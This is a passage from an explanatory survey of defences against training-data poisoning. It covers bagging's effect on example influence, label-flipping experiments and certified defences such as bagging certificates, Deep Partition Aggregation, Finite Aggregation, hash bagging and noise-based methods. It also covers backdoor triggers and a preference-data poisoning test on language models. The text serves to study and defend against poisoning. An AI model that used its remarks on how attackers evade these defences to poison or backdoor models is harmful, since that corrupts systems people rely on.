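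In *Bagging Equalizes Influence*, Grandvalet (2004) had found a similar effect in ordinary bagging two decades earlier. The paper measured each example's leverage, which is how much the fitted value at a point moves when the recorded value there changes by one unit. In a smooth curve fitted to simulated data, an isolated point at the edge had a leverage of 0.97, so the curve passed almost exactly through it. Each bagged sample was drawn with replacement, n times from the n examples, and had a 63% chance of containing this point, so bagging reduced the point's leverage to about 0.63 of its original value. Two neighbouring points at the other edge kept about 0.86 of their combined leverage, because 86% of the samples contained at least one of them.

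If one member of a cluster is enough to produce its full effect, the fraction of influence that remains is the chance that a sample contains any member:

| Number of nearly identical examples | Bagging with m = n | Subbagging with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 2 | 86% | 19% |
| 5 | 99% | 41% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 88% |

Grandvalet also checked that the effect came from omitting examples rather than repeating them. Counting repeated examples only once gave nearly the same curve as bagging. Giving the omitted examples a small weight instead of none gave a curve closer to the one fitted without bagging. Drawing 63% of the examples without replacement also gave nearly the same results as bagging.

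In another experiment, Grandvalet fitted linear regressions with 30 variables to sets of 60 simulated examples. Bagging left the average leverage at 0.5 but halved its standard deviation, shifting influence from the strongest examples to weaker ones. When Grandvalet corrupted one example at a time, bagging improved the predictions considerably if that example had high leverage and made them worse if it had low leverage. An attacker who expects bagging therefore has reason to use many examples with moderate influence instead of one extreme outlier.

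Spreading influence can also weaken a method that was already robust. Grandvalet estimated the centre of 20 random numbers, some of which came from a contaminating source with the same centre but ten times the spread. The table gives the variance of each estimate over 1,000 repetitions, so lower is better:

| Chance that a number is contaminated | Average | Median | Bagged median |
|---|---|---|---|
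| 0% | 0.050 | 0.069 | 0.061 |
| 5% | 0.321 | 0.077 | 0.068 |
| 20% | 1.062 | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| 70% | 3.565 | 1.121 | 1.544 |

Bagging has no effect on the average, which already gives every number equal weight. It slightly improved the median at 5% and 20% contamination, but made it considerably worse at 70%, where numbers far from the middle were likely to be contaminated. At 20%, switching from the average to the median cut the variance by about 90%, and bagging the median cut it by another 6%. Grandvalet recommends standard robust methods over bagging for linear models, and considers bagging more useful for non-linear ones, where influential points are harder to identify.

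### Tests against poisoned data

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, argued that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier, so bagging should reduce their influence. They tested bagging on a widely used spam filter and on a system that detects attacks on websites, and called the preliminary results "very promising".

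The argument is strongest for a few isolated poisoned examples. If a spammer sends hundreds of similar messages, they form a cluster, and nearly every full-size bagged sample would contain some of them. Biggio and colleagues also cite evidence that bagging works better when the most outlying examples are less likely to be selected. Weighting the selection this way makes it a kind of filter, and it has the weaknesses of filters described earlier.

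Random forests are a useful test case because they already use bagging. Random label flips hardly harmed them in Khan and Abusaqer's tests with ten classes. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, found much larger losses on data with only two classes, where all mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label. With 20% of labels flipped, a forest lost between 6.1 and 7.6 points on three of their four datasets.

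They compared one forest with groups of up to 21 forests that decided by majority vote. They used a hash function to help divide the training data into equal, non-overlapping parts, one for each forest. The results on the same three datasets, averaged over five runs, were:

| Dataset | One forest, clean | One forest, 30% flipped | 21 forests, clean | 21 forests, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
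| Musk2 (molecules) | 91.9% | 75.8% | 88.2% | 84.5% |
| Android malware | 98.8% | 82.8% | 97.1% | 96.5% |
| Spambase (email) | 94.9% | 84.1% | 90.1% | 90.1% |

Each part had about the same share of flipped labels as the full set, so the improvement cannot have come from cleaner data. It likely came from limiting how many trees each wrong label affects. In a standard forest, about 63% of the trees train on any given example, so they tend to repeat the same mistakes. With 21 separate forests, a wrong label reaches only one of them, and the others can outvote it. But the group had lower clean accuracy, and on Spambase the single forest was still more accurate when 10% of the labels were flipped, at 91.7% against 90.5%.

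Bagging does not always make a model more robust than its alternatives. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) trained ten kinds of model to sort 8,054 malware samples into seven families. They randomly flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels in each family. The random forest's accuracy started at about 98% and fell steadily as more labels were flipped. The SVM's accuracy started at about 96% and hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were flipped.

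In Khan and Abusaqer's tests, by contrast, the forest was far more stable than the linear SVM. The two studies used different data and features, and possibly different values of C. If 60% of a family's labels are wrong and spread evenly over six other families, the correct label is still the most common, at 40% against 10% for each of the others. A model that pools many examples can still find the right answer, while deep decision trees may fit individual wrong labels. A smooth, well-regularised model may limit the influence of such errors better than bagging does.

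Those tests all flipped labels at random. In *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025), the attacker flips labels to make a classifier miss examples of one chosen class. Bena and colleagues question whether a defender should spread poisoned examples evenly over the base models. They estimate how suspicious each example is and use the estimate to decide which model trains on it. They report better robustness than existing ensembles, provided that the training set is robust enough. If the estimates are good, concentrating the poison in fewer models limits how many of the ensemble's votes it can change. Ten poisoned examples could change ten votes if each went to a different model, but only one if they all went to the same model.

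## Certificates from voting over many random subsamples

Limiting the influence of each poisoned example makes an attack harder but doesn't guarantee that it fails. Voting over many small subsamples can provide a guarantee, which Jia and colleagues derived for ordinary bagging. For each test input, they compute a certified poisoning size, r*, the largest number of poisoned examples for which the ensemble's prediction provably stays the same.

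A single small random subsample is likely to contain no poisoned examples. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, study a learner that trains once, on √(n/r) examples drawn at random, where n is the number of training examples and r is the number poisoned. With 60,000 training examples and 100 poisoned ones, the learner draws about 24 examples, and the chance that any are poisoned is about 4%. They prove that if a task is learnable without an attack, this learner can still learn it, provided that r grows more slowly than n and the attacker can't predict which examples will be drawn. But we can't tell whether a particular subsample is clean, so certifying a particular prediction requires training models on many subsamples and taking a vote.

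### How many votes an attack can change

Jia and colleagues draw each subsample with replacement, so the chance of a clean draw is (1 − r/n)^m, as given earlier. The share of subsamples that contain at least one poisoned example is therefore

s = 1 − (1 − r/n)^m.

Suppose the attacker only modifies existing examples. Each possible subsample of the clean training set can then be paired with the subsample at the same positions in the poisoned set. The two subsamples differ only if they include a modified example, which is true of a share s of the pairs, so the attack can change at most a share s of the votes. Moving one vote from the top class to the runner-up narrows the lead by two votes, so the prediction is safe if the gap between the top two classes' shares of the vote is greater than 2s.

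*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives the same argument when comparing random subsets with its own method, which uses fixed ones. With 60,000 training images, 100 poisoned images and subsamples of 100 images each, the chance s that a subsample contains a poisoned image is 15.4%. No attack of this size can change a prediction with a gap above 30.7 percentage points.

### From a sample of votes to a certificate

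The shares in this argument refer to all possible subsamples. There are about 10^478 ways to make 100 picks from 60,000 images, so the defender has to estimate the shares from a sample, much as a pollster does:

1. Draw N subsamples of m examples each, with replacement.
2. Train a base model on each one, using any learning algorithm.
3. For each test input, count the votes for every class.
4. From the counts, calculate a lower bound p₁ on the leading class's true share and an upper bound p₂ on the runner-up's.
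5. Find the largest r for which the gap p₁ − p₂ is still wide enough. If p₁ is not above p₂, abstain from predicting.

Step 4 uses the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to bound an unknown proportion. If 900 of 1,000 models vote "stop", the lower bound is the true share of "stop" votes at which the probability of getting 900 or more equals an error allowance that the defender sets in advance. The method uses exact binomial probabilities, so it is valid for any number of models.

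Jia and colleagues use the same N models for all test inputs and limit the probability that any certificate is wrong to α = 0.001. Each extra input is another chance for a bound to be wrong, so they divide α equally among the inputs (the Bonferroni correction), and then among the classes. With 10,000 test images and ten classes, each bound can have at most a one in 100 million chance of being wrong.

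This caution makes the guaranteed gap smaller than the observed one. If 900 of 1,000 models vote for one class and the other 100 for another, the observed gap is 80 points. With the allowance split over 10,000 test images, the leader's true share is only guaranteed to be at least about 83.8%, which leaves a gap of about 68 points.

### What the Neyman-Pearson lemma adds

Pairing the subsamples works only if the training set stays the same size. If an attacker inserts or deletes examples, the positions no longer match and the probability of every subsample changes. Jia and colleagues cover these cases with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests.

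The defender knows that at least a share p₁ of the subsamples lead to a vote for "stop", but not which ones, and wants to know how low that share could fall after the attack. By the lemma, the share falls lowest when the "stop" votes come, as far as possible, from the subsamples whose probability the attack reduces most.

An attack sorts the possible subsamples into three groups:

- Some contain an original example that the attacker removed or overwrote. They can't occur after the attack.
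- Some contain a poisoned example. They couldn't occur before the attack.
- The rest contain only untouched examples and can occur both before and after.

In the worst case, every subsample in the first group had voted "stop", so the attack removes those votes, and every subsample in the second group votes for the runner-up. The third group's votes don't change.

Let n′ be the size of the training set after the attack and t = max(n, n′) − r the smallest number of examples that can remain untouched. A subsample of untouched examples had probability 1/n^m before the attack and has 1/n′^m after it. The worst case therefore gives:

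- leading class after the attack: at least (n/n′)^m · (p₁ − 1 + (t/n)^m)
- any other class after the attack: at most 1 − (t/n′)^m + (n/n′)^m · p₂

The prediction survives if the first quantity is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (n′/n)^m and rearranging gives the general condition:

(n′/n)^m − 2(t/n)^m + 1 < p₁ − p₂, for every n′ from n − r to n + r.

The certified poisoning size r* is the largest r that satisfies this condition. Strictly, Jia and colleagues also subtract two rounding terms from the gap, because the probability of any group of subsamples is a whole multiple of 1/n^m. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* derives the condition without these terms and presents its certificate as tighter. In the example of 100 picks from 60,000 images, each term is smaller than 10^−477, so leaving them out makes no practical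 difference.

### Closed forms and a worked example

If the attacker only modifies examples, n′ = n and the condition becomes 2(1 − (1 − r/n)^m) < gap, as in the pairing argument. Solving it for r gives

r* = ⌈n(1 − (1 − gap/2)^(1/m)) − 1⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For an attacker who can only delete, gap replaces gap/2, because the leader can lose votes but the attacker has no poisoned examples with which to win any for the runner-up. For an attacker who can only insert, the result is ⌈n((1 + gap)^(1/m) − 1) − 1⌉.

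With 60,000 training examples and a gap of 0.8, the certified poisoning sizes are:

| Subsample size m | Examples modified | Examples only deleted | Examples only inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,013 | 3,134 | 1,187 |
| 100 | 305 | 957 | 353 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 96 | 35 |

With subsamples of m = 100 examples and r = 305 modified training examples, 39.93% of subsamples contain a modified example. Twice that is 79.86%, just under the gap in vote share between the top two labels. One more modified example raises the doubled figure to 80.06%, which exceeds the gap, so the proof no longer works.

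The column for modified examples also covers attackers who mix modification, deletion and insertion. Jia and colleagues show that for small enough r, the most damaging choice of n′ is n. Every r that could be certified is small enough, because a gap can't exceed 1. In their experiments, certified accuracies for modification and mixed attacks were identical.

The gap of 0.8 in the table is between the bounds, after allowing for sampling error. If 0.8 is only the observed gap, from 900 votes against 100, the certified size at m = 100 drops from 305 to about 246. With 1,000 models, the certified size can be at most 393, even if they all agree, compared with 414 for infinitely many models in full agreement.

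The formula depends on n and r only through the share r/n. Since at least half of the subsamples must be clean even when the vote is unanimous, the largest poison share that the method can certify against is about 0.69/m, however large the training set. The defender would need subsamples of at most 13 examples to certify a prediction against a poison share of 5%, the lowest that Khan and Abusaqer tested. For the 0.01% that an attacker could have controlled in LAION-400M, subsamples could contain up to about 6,900 images.

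A defender who wants more accurate base models must therefore accept a smaller certified share. Every learner faces some trade-off of this kind. Gao and colleagues prove that when an attacker can corrupt a fixed share of the data and target one chosen input, no learner can guarantee low error for every source of data, even among sources that a linear boundary classifies perfectly.

### Results on handwritten digits

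Certified accuracy at r is the fraction of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly with a certified poisoning size of at least r. On MNIST, Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% at r = 100, using 1,000 neural networks that each trained on 100 picks from the 60,000 images. An attacker could alter any 100 training images in any way, and the vote over all possible subsamples would still be correct for at least 91.1% of the test digits. A digit counts towards the 91.1% if about 740 of the 1,000 networks classify it correctly, or somewhat fewer if the other votes are split among several classes.

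The figure is pessimistic about any single attack. As Levine and Feizi point out, this measure allows the attacker to choose a different set of 100 poisoned images for each test input, picking those that do the most harm to that input. A real attacker has to use the same 100 images for every input.

Jia and colleagues compared bagging with earlier certified defences on an easier task, telling handwritten 1s from 7s. They trained each of 1,000 base models on 50 random draws from a training set of 13,007 images. With 50 poisoned images, bagging's certified accuracy was 96.95%. The earlier methods had a certified accuracy of zero, although the researchers had tuned them to be about as accurate as bagging without poison.

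One of these methods trains with differential privacy, which adds noise to training so that no single example can affect the model much. Another, which combines two earlier proposals, randomly flips pixels and labels throughout the training set, and certifies a number of changed values rather than changed images. An attacker who rewrites 50 images can change 39,250 values (784 pixels and a label in each), so the certificate has to be very large to cover even a few whole images. The comparison shows that bagging works well against attackers who can replace entire examples, but it is weaker evidence about attackers who can make only small changes.

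Training more base models raised certified accuracy because it tightened the bounds on the votes. Changing α made little difference. Larger subsamples improved accuracy without an attack but made certified accuracy fall faster as r grew.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate guarantees that one prediction is stable, not that it is correct. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme example of a learner that ignores its training data and always answers "negative". Its predictions are certified against any amount of poison, but it is wrong about every positive case. Gao and colleagues note that known methods certify wrong predictions as well as right ones, since a learner usually can't be sure which are which.

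Balcan and colleagues show when a prediction can be certified as correct. Suppose a straight line separates real stop signs from real speed-limit signs perfectly, and the attacker has corrupted at most 2% of the training photographs. The true line then misclassifies at most 2% of the corrupted set. If every line with an error of 2% or less on that set labels a new photograph "stop", then the true line does too, so the answer is correct. Unlike bagging's certificate, this argument requires knowing in advance that a straight line is the right kind of rule.

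Certificates can also cover backdoors. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) states the guarantee for a test input that carries a trigger. If a classifier trained on clean data would classify the input correctly, the classifier trained on poisoned data does too, as long as the number of poisoned examples is within that input's certified size. The defender has to calculate the certificate for the input with the trigger on it. For example, if the trigger is a sticker on a stop sign, a certificate for the sign without the sticker does not cover the sign with it.

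The theorem applies to a vote over all possible subsamples, but the defender can train only N models. In the worst case for the 305 modified examples in the table, the two leading classes get 50.07% and 49.93% of all possible votes. The right class still wins the vote over all subsamples, but a fresh set of 1,000 models would pick the wrong class almost half the time. A defender who needs the actual vote to be correct has to leave some margin below r*, or abstain when the count is close.

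As with a single subsample, the draws must stay secret. With 1,000 subsamples of 100 picks from 60,000 images, an average image appears in fewer than two subsamples, but by chance about 100 images appear in seven or more. An attacker who knew the draws in advance could reach about half of the base models by poisoning those 100 images, compared with about 15% by poisoning 100 images without that knowledge.

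The certificate covers only the data that the defender subsamples. Jia and colleagues raised their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 considerably by building the base models on a network pretrained on ImageNet. The guarantee then holds only if nobody poisoned that network.

### How pessimistic the certificate is

Jia and colleagues prove that their certificate is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger number from the same vote shares without assuming something about the learning algorithm. For any r above r*, they construct a learning algorithm and a poisoned training set. The algorithm produces the same vote shares on clean data, but on the poisoned set the leading class loses or ties. As in the worst case of the Neyman-Pearson argument, the algorithm votes for the runner-up whenever its subsample contains a poisoned example.

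A single poisoned example in a subsample seldom controls the model trained on it. A network trained on 99 clean digits and one altered digit will usually classify an unrelated test digit as it would have without the alteration. Rose and Oprea call the assumption that one poisoned example controls the model pessimistic. Their more general method yields exactly the same certificate for attackers who replace whole examples.

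Defenders who know how their base models work can certify robustness to more poisoning. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many label flips each base model can withstand, and uses these numbers to certify the vote. For very wide neural networks, which are easier to analyse mathematically, this gave much larger certificates than assuming that an attacker controls the vote of every affected model. The improvement applies only to label flips, and to ensembles whose models train on separate parts of the data.

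A test with language models also suggests that voting protects better than its certificates indicate. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that alters 10% of the data used to teach a model people's preferences, aiming to insert a chosen subject into the model's output. When the subject was Starbucks, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single small model and 1.56% against a vote among 20 models, each trained on its own part of the data. For Donald Trump, the rates were 35.7% and 1.49%.

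If the altered examples were spread over the whole dataset, all 20 models trained on some of them, so a certificate that counts affected models would have guaranteed nothing. The vote probably helped because each model produced the attacker's subject only some of the time, so the others could outvote it. Voting would not help in this way against an attack that made every model respond reliably to a trigger, and the random forests in Khan and Abusaqer's tests had no protection against such an attack.

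### When the training set is already poisoned

Jia and colleagues state their theorem in terms of votes on the clean training set. Other certificates also start from the clean set, including those in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) and *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024). But a defender may have only the poisoned set, in which case they can't count the votes the theorem requires.

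The proof still works because it applies to any starting dataset and the distance between two datasets is the same in both directions. If an attacker changed 100 examples in the clean set to produce the present one, changing those 100 back restores it. Suppose the defender counts votes on the present set and finds a certified size of 150 for some prediction. Every dataset within 150 changes of the present set then gives the same prediction. If the attacker changed no more than 150 examples, the clean set is one of those datasets, so the prediction matches the one that clean data would have produced.

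This reversal helps the defender when attackers can only insert examples. Deleting the inserted examples recovers the clean data, so the defender can use the formula for deletions. With a gap of 0.8 on the present set and m = 100, the certificate then covers 957 inserted examples, compared with 353 when the votes come from the clean set.

Poisoning can make certificates smaller, though. Suppose the gap on clean data is 0.8, so that no change to 305 or fewer examples can alter the prediction at m = 100. An attacker who modifies 100 examples can narrow the gap to about 0.49. The defender, counting votes on the poisoned set, then finds a certified size of 169, which still covers the 100 modified examples. If the attacker modifies 200 examples, the prediction stays the same, but the defender may no longer be able to certify it against 200 changes. The 91.1% for MNIST comes from votes on clean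 data. With 100 poisoned training images, the ideal vote would still classify that share of digits correctly, but the defender might be able to certify fewer of them.

If the attacker exceeds the certified size, the certificate can be misleading. With 1,000 poisoned images among 60,000 and m = 100, about 81% of the subsamples contain at least one poisoned image. If all the models trained on those subsamples give the attacker's answer, that answer wins by at least 63 percentage points and has a certified size of at least 225. The certificate is valid, since changing 225 images would not alter the result, but it does not cover the clean dataset, which differs by 1,000 images. The defender cannot detect this from the votes, and so needs some other reason to believe that the attacker controlled no more than r* examples, such as a limit on how much data any one contributor can supply.

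## Partitions, other sampling schemes and added noise

When a defender draws subsamples independently, the number of base models that train on a given poisoned example is random. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, fixes that number at one. The defender divides the training set into N disjoint partitions, trains one base model on each and takes a vote of their predictions.

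### One example, one vote

A hash function assigns each example to a partition. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by N, the number of partitions, and use the remainder as the partition's number. Because the result depends only on the example itself, an insertion or deletion changes one partition and leaves the others unchanged. If the defender instead assigned examples to partitions in rotation, one insertion at the front would move every later example to another partition and could change every model.

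Training on an unchanged partition must also produce the same model each time, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each partition before training and give each partition its own fixed random seed. Using different seeds makes the models' errors less alike and the vote more accurate.

Each inserted or deleted example can then change at most one vote, and each changed vote narrows the lead by at most two. The certified poisoning size is

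r* = ⌊(votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up)/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If ties go to the runner-up, the defender subtracts one from the gap first. Suppose that 31 of 50 models answer "stop", 15 answer "speed limit" and four give other answers. The gap is 16, so eight insertions can at worst produce a tie at 23 votes each. The answer "stop" is safe against eight insertions if it wins ties and against seven if it doesn't.

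Altering an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different partition. The same vote therefore withstands only four alterations, or three if "stop" loses ties.

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 43-class dataset of German road signs. The last column gives the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy is still 50%.

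| Dataset | Partitions | Images in each | Accuracy of one base model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |
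| Road signs | 50 | about 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | about 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

A vote among N models can never withstand more than N/2 changes, so large certificates require many partitions. But each added partition leaves less data for each model. On MNIST, where 20 images are enough to train a model that is right half the time, extra partitions raised the median certificate, but on CIFAR-10 they lowered it from nine changes to five.

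The best number of partitions also depends on the size of the attack. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. At 10 changes to the training data, certified accuracy was 46.44% with 50 partitions and 44.31% with 250. At 20 changes, it was 19.36% with 50 partitions and 34.01% with 250.

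Certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi's variant for this case first learns features from all the images without their labels. Each base model then needs only its own partition's labels to learn the classes. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions, clean accuracy rose from 44.52% to 89.02%, and half of the test images had certificates against at least 392 label flips. The guarantee does not hold if the attacker can also alter the images.

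### Overlapping parts and a second round of voting

The basic certificate assumes that every model the attacker affects originally voted for the leading class and switches to the runner-up. In practice, some of those models had already voted for another class. Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation method takes this into account.

To match 50 ordinary partitions, the defender might split the data into 1,600 small parts and send each part to 32 of 1,600 base models. Each model then trains on 32 parts, which is still a fiftieth of the data, and each example still reaches a fiftieth of the models. Suppose that, of the 32 models trained on a certain part, 20 vote for the leader, eight for the runner-up and four for other classes. An attacker who inserts an example there can narrow the gap by two votes for each of the 20 models and by one for each of the four, but the other eight already vote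 for the runner-up. The gap can therefore narrow by at most 44 votes, whereas the basic argument would assume 64. The defender calculates this total for every part, and the worst attack with r changes uses the r parts with the highest totals.

The largest improvements in certified accuracy on each dataset were:

| Dataset | Insertions and deletions | Deep Partition Aggregation | Finite Aggregation |
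|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 300 | 77.12% (1,200 models) | 80.17% (38,400 models) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 46.44% (50 models) | 50.31% (1,600 models) |
| Road signs | 15 | 30.19% (100 models) | 34.96% (3,200 models) |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, because each model had as much data as before. The price is 32 times as many models.

If the number of copies grows without limit and the assignment is random, every model keeps each example independently with a fixed probability, which is random subsampling. Disjoint partitions and random subsampling are therefore the two extremes of one family of schemes, and Finite Aggregation lies between them.

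Run-off voting, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the same partitions but changes how the defender counts the votes. The models vote once to select the two leading classes, and then all of them choose between those two. Suppose that 20 of 50 models answer "stop", 16 answer "speed limit" and 14 answer with various other signs. In a single round the gap is four votes, so two changed votes can erase it. If 11 of the 14 prefer "stop" to "speed limit", the second round ends 31 to 19, and erasing that gap takes six changed votes. An attacker could also try to get a different class into the second round against "stop", so the certificate has to cover both rounds.

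### Hash bagging

Disjoint partitions together make up the whole dataset, so the defender cannot choose the number of models and the size of each training set independently. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) remove this restriction with hash bagging. The method divides the data with one hash function and, if the defender wants more models than that division provides, divides the same data again with another.

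To train 1,000 models on about 100 images each from a set of 60,000, hash bagging takes 600 subsets from the first hash function and 400 from the second, so no image is in more than two subsets. With random draws of the same size, an attacker who knew the draws could affect about half of the models by poisoning 100 images. Under hash bagging, inserting 100 images can affect at most 200 models, whatever the attacker knows. Altering 100 images can affect at most 400, because the old and new versions of each image can each affect two subsets.

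### One poisoned set for all targets

Certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could choose a different poisoned set for each test input. Chen and colleagues instead calculate how many predictions a single poisoned set can change at once.

A vote among five models shows the difference. Suppose that three photographs of stop signs each get three correct votes and two wrong ones:

| Photograph | Models that answer correctly |
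|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 and 3 |
| B | 3, 4 and 5 |
| C | 1, 2 and 4 |

Changing one correct vote would overturn any of the three predictions, so none has a certificate against even one inserted example. But one insertion affects only one model, and no model votes correctly on all three photographs, so at least one prediction must stay correct. The collective certificate is therefore one in three, although it doesn't identify which one.

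Chen and colleagues write the search for the worst attack on a test set as an integer program. Each training example gets a variable that is 1 if the attacker changes it and 0 otherwise, and the goal is to find the choice of at most r changes that alters the most predictions. Solving this exactly can take time exponential in the number of test inputs, so they split the test set into small groups, find the worst attack on each group and add up the altered predictions. The total may overstate what one attack can do, so the certificate is valid but conservative. With groups of one input, it is the same as the ordinary certificate.

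Wang and colleagues measured the difference for a single insertion or deletion. With 50 partitions on CIFAR-10, treating each image separately certified 67.85% of the test images, and the collective calculation guaranteed an accuracy of 68.79%. On MNIST there was no difference. One change can do so little damage that we can infer little from these results about larger attacks. Collective certificates are also the wrong measure when the attacker cares about one particular input, such as their own loan application.

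### Random or fixed assignment

A certificate from random draws has a small chance of being wrong, which Jia and colleagues limited to 0.1% for a whole test set. Wang and colleagues point out that a deployed system keeps receiving new inputs. Either the chance that at least one certificate is wrong grows over time, or each new certificate has to meet a stricter standard than the last. With fixed partitions, the N votes are the full set rather than a sample, so the count is exact and the certificate applies to the classifier that the defender uses.

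Sampling error also makes close votes impossible to certify. With 1,000 models and the error allowance that Jia and colleagues used for 10,000 test images, the bound on a vote share near one half is about nine percentage points from the observed share. A prediction that leads by 10 points may then not be certified, whereas with 1,000 fixed partitions the same lead would be safe against about 50 insertions.

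Random draws can certify more changes than partitions when the lead is large. For MNIST subsets of 50 images and a lead of 80 percentage points, 1,200 partitions certify 480 insertions or deletions but 240 alterations. The bagging formula gives 609 alterations for the same lead, or about 490 after allowing for the sampling error of 1,000 models. Random draws do better because several poisoned examples sometimes fall into the same subsample, and because an altered example stays in the same subsamples and so doesn't affect a second set of models.

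In tests on CIFAR-10, Deep Partition Aggregation certified more than 46% of the test images against 10 poisoned examples and about 34% against 20. Wang and colleagues report under 40% and under 25% for random selection. These comparisons are fair if the attacker inserts images. But altering 10 existing images counts as 20 changes under the partition method, so its 34% should then be compared with random selection's figure of under 40%, and the ranking could reverse.

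Chen and colleagues stress that fixed assignment requires both the choice of subsets and the training to be reproducible, since otherwise the prediction might change from one run to the next even without an attack.

In return, the defender doesn't need to keep the hash function secret. An attacker who knows it can steer a poisoned image into any partition by making a few pixels slightly brighter or darker, but the certificate already assumes the worst case, in which every poisoned example reaches a different model. A public hash would be dangerous as a rule for deciding which examples to keep. Here, choosing a partition gives the attacker no extra influence, because every example reaches exactly one model anyway. Secrecy would still help a little in practice, since 480 insertions falling at random into 1,200 partitions would reach only about 396 of them instead of 480.

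### Why a trigger escapes the certificate

All of these certificates start from the votes on one input. Suppose 900 of 1,000 base models read a plain stop sign correctly. If an attacker puts a sticker on the sign, every model receives a different input, and even some models trained on clean data may misread it because the sticker hides part of the sign. If the clean models would split 550 to 450 on the altered sign, the attacker needs far fewer poisoned examples to change the majority vote than you would estimate from the votes on the plain sign.

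Counting the votes again with the sticker on the sign certifies only that poisoning did not change the answer for the stickered sign. It doesn't show that the stickered sign gets the same answer as the plain one, and the defender can't repeat the count in advance for every trigger an attacker might invent.

Randomised smoothing can defend against both changes at once. The defender adds random noise to the inputs and takes the majority answer over many noisy versions. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, noisy copies of the original and altered images look much alike. No model's average output can then differ much between the two, however the attacker influenced its training.

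BagFlip, a 2022 method by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, combines this idea with bagging. As Rose and Oprea describe it, BagFlip draws each subsample with replacement and then, with a set probability, replaces each feature and label with a random value. The certificate covers attackers who change up to a certain number of values, by any amount, in each poisoned example and in the test input. The method works only with features that take a fixed number of values. To certify against label changes, it also needs as many possible feature values as there are classes. It therefore cannot certify a ten-class task on black-and-white images, which have two pixel values, against attackers who change labels.

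### A framework for several kinds of noise

Rose and Oprea's own method is more general, because the subsampling, the feature noise and the label noise are separate choices. For each base model, the defender:

1. draws a random subsample of m training examples;
2. adds noise to the features and, if wanted, to the labels;
3. adds noise to the test input;
4. trains the model on the noisy subsample and records its answer for the noisy test input.

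The attacker can alter up to r training examples, moving the features of each by a distance of at most ε_f, and can move the test input by at most ε_te. A separate setting determines whether the attacker can also change labels.

In plain bagging, a subsample counts as lost as soon as it contains a poisoned example. With noise, the loss is only partial, because the noisy version of a slightly altered image could almost as easily have come from the original. Rose and Oprea measure the loss with f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. The simplest is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the attack moves the distribution of noisy data by a total variation distance of at most τ, no class can gain or lose more than a share τ of the vote. The prediction is then safe if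 the gap between the top two vote shares is greater than 2τ.

For bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ, they derive the bound

τ = Σ P(s) · [2Φ(√(s·ε_f² + ε_te²) / (2σ)) − 1].

In this formula, s is the number of poisoned examples in the subsample, and P(s) is the binomial probability of drawing s poisoned examples in m draws when the poisoned share is r/n. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The term in square brackets measures how easily clean and altered data can be told apart after the noise is added. If the noise is zero and the test input is unaltered, this term is 1 whenever s is at least 1, and the formula reduces to the bagging certificate.

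Suppose that the attacker alters 300 of 60,000 images, each by a distance of 1, and that subsamples contain 100 images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance of 1 is equivalent to changing a single pixel from black to white, or all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by about 0.036. The formula gives these minimum gaps in vote share:

| Noise σ | Gap needed if the attacker alters only training images | Gap needed if the test image also moves by 1 |
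|---|---|---|
| None | 79 points | No certificate |
| 0.5 | 57 points | No certificate |
| 1 | 33 points | 89 points |
| 2 | 17 points | 47 points |

A larger σ lowers the gap the defender needs, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, which reduces the gap the models achieve. A full certificate uses a family of f-divergences and can be tighter than this one. For BagFlip's noise and attackers, Rose and Oprea's method gives exactly BagFlip's certificates and can compute them faster.

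Their experiments used 10,000 base models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Against backdoors, they compared the method with RAB, an earlier defence that adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set without subsampling. When the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and both training and test images could be changed by a distance of up to 1, RAB's certified accuracy was trivial once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. The new method still certified over 45% of test images when 2% of the training images (about 260 of 13,007) were poisoned.

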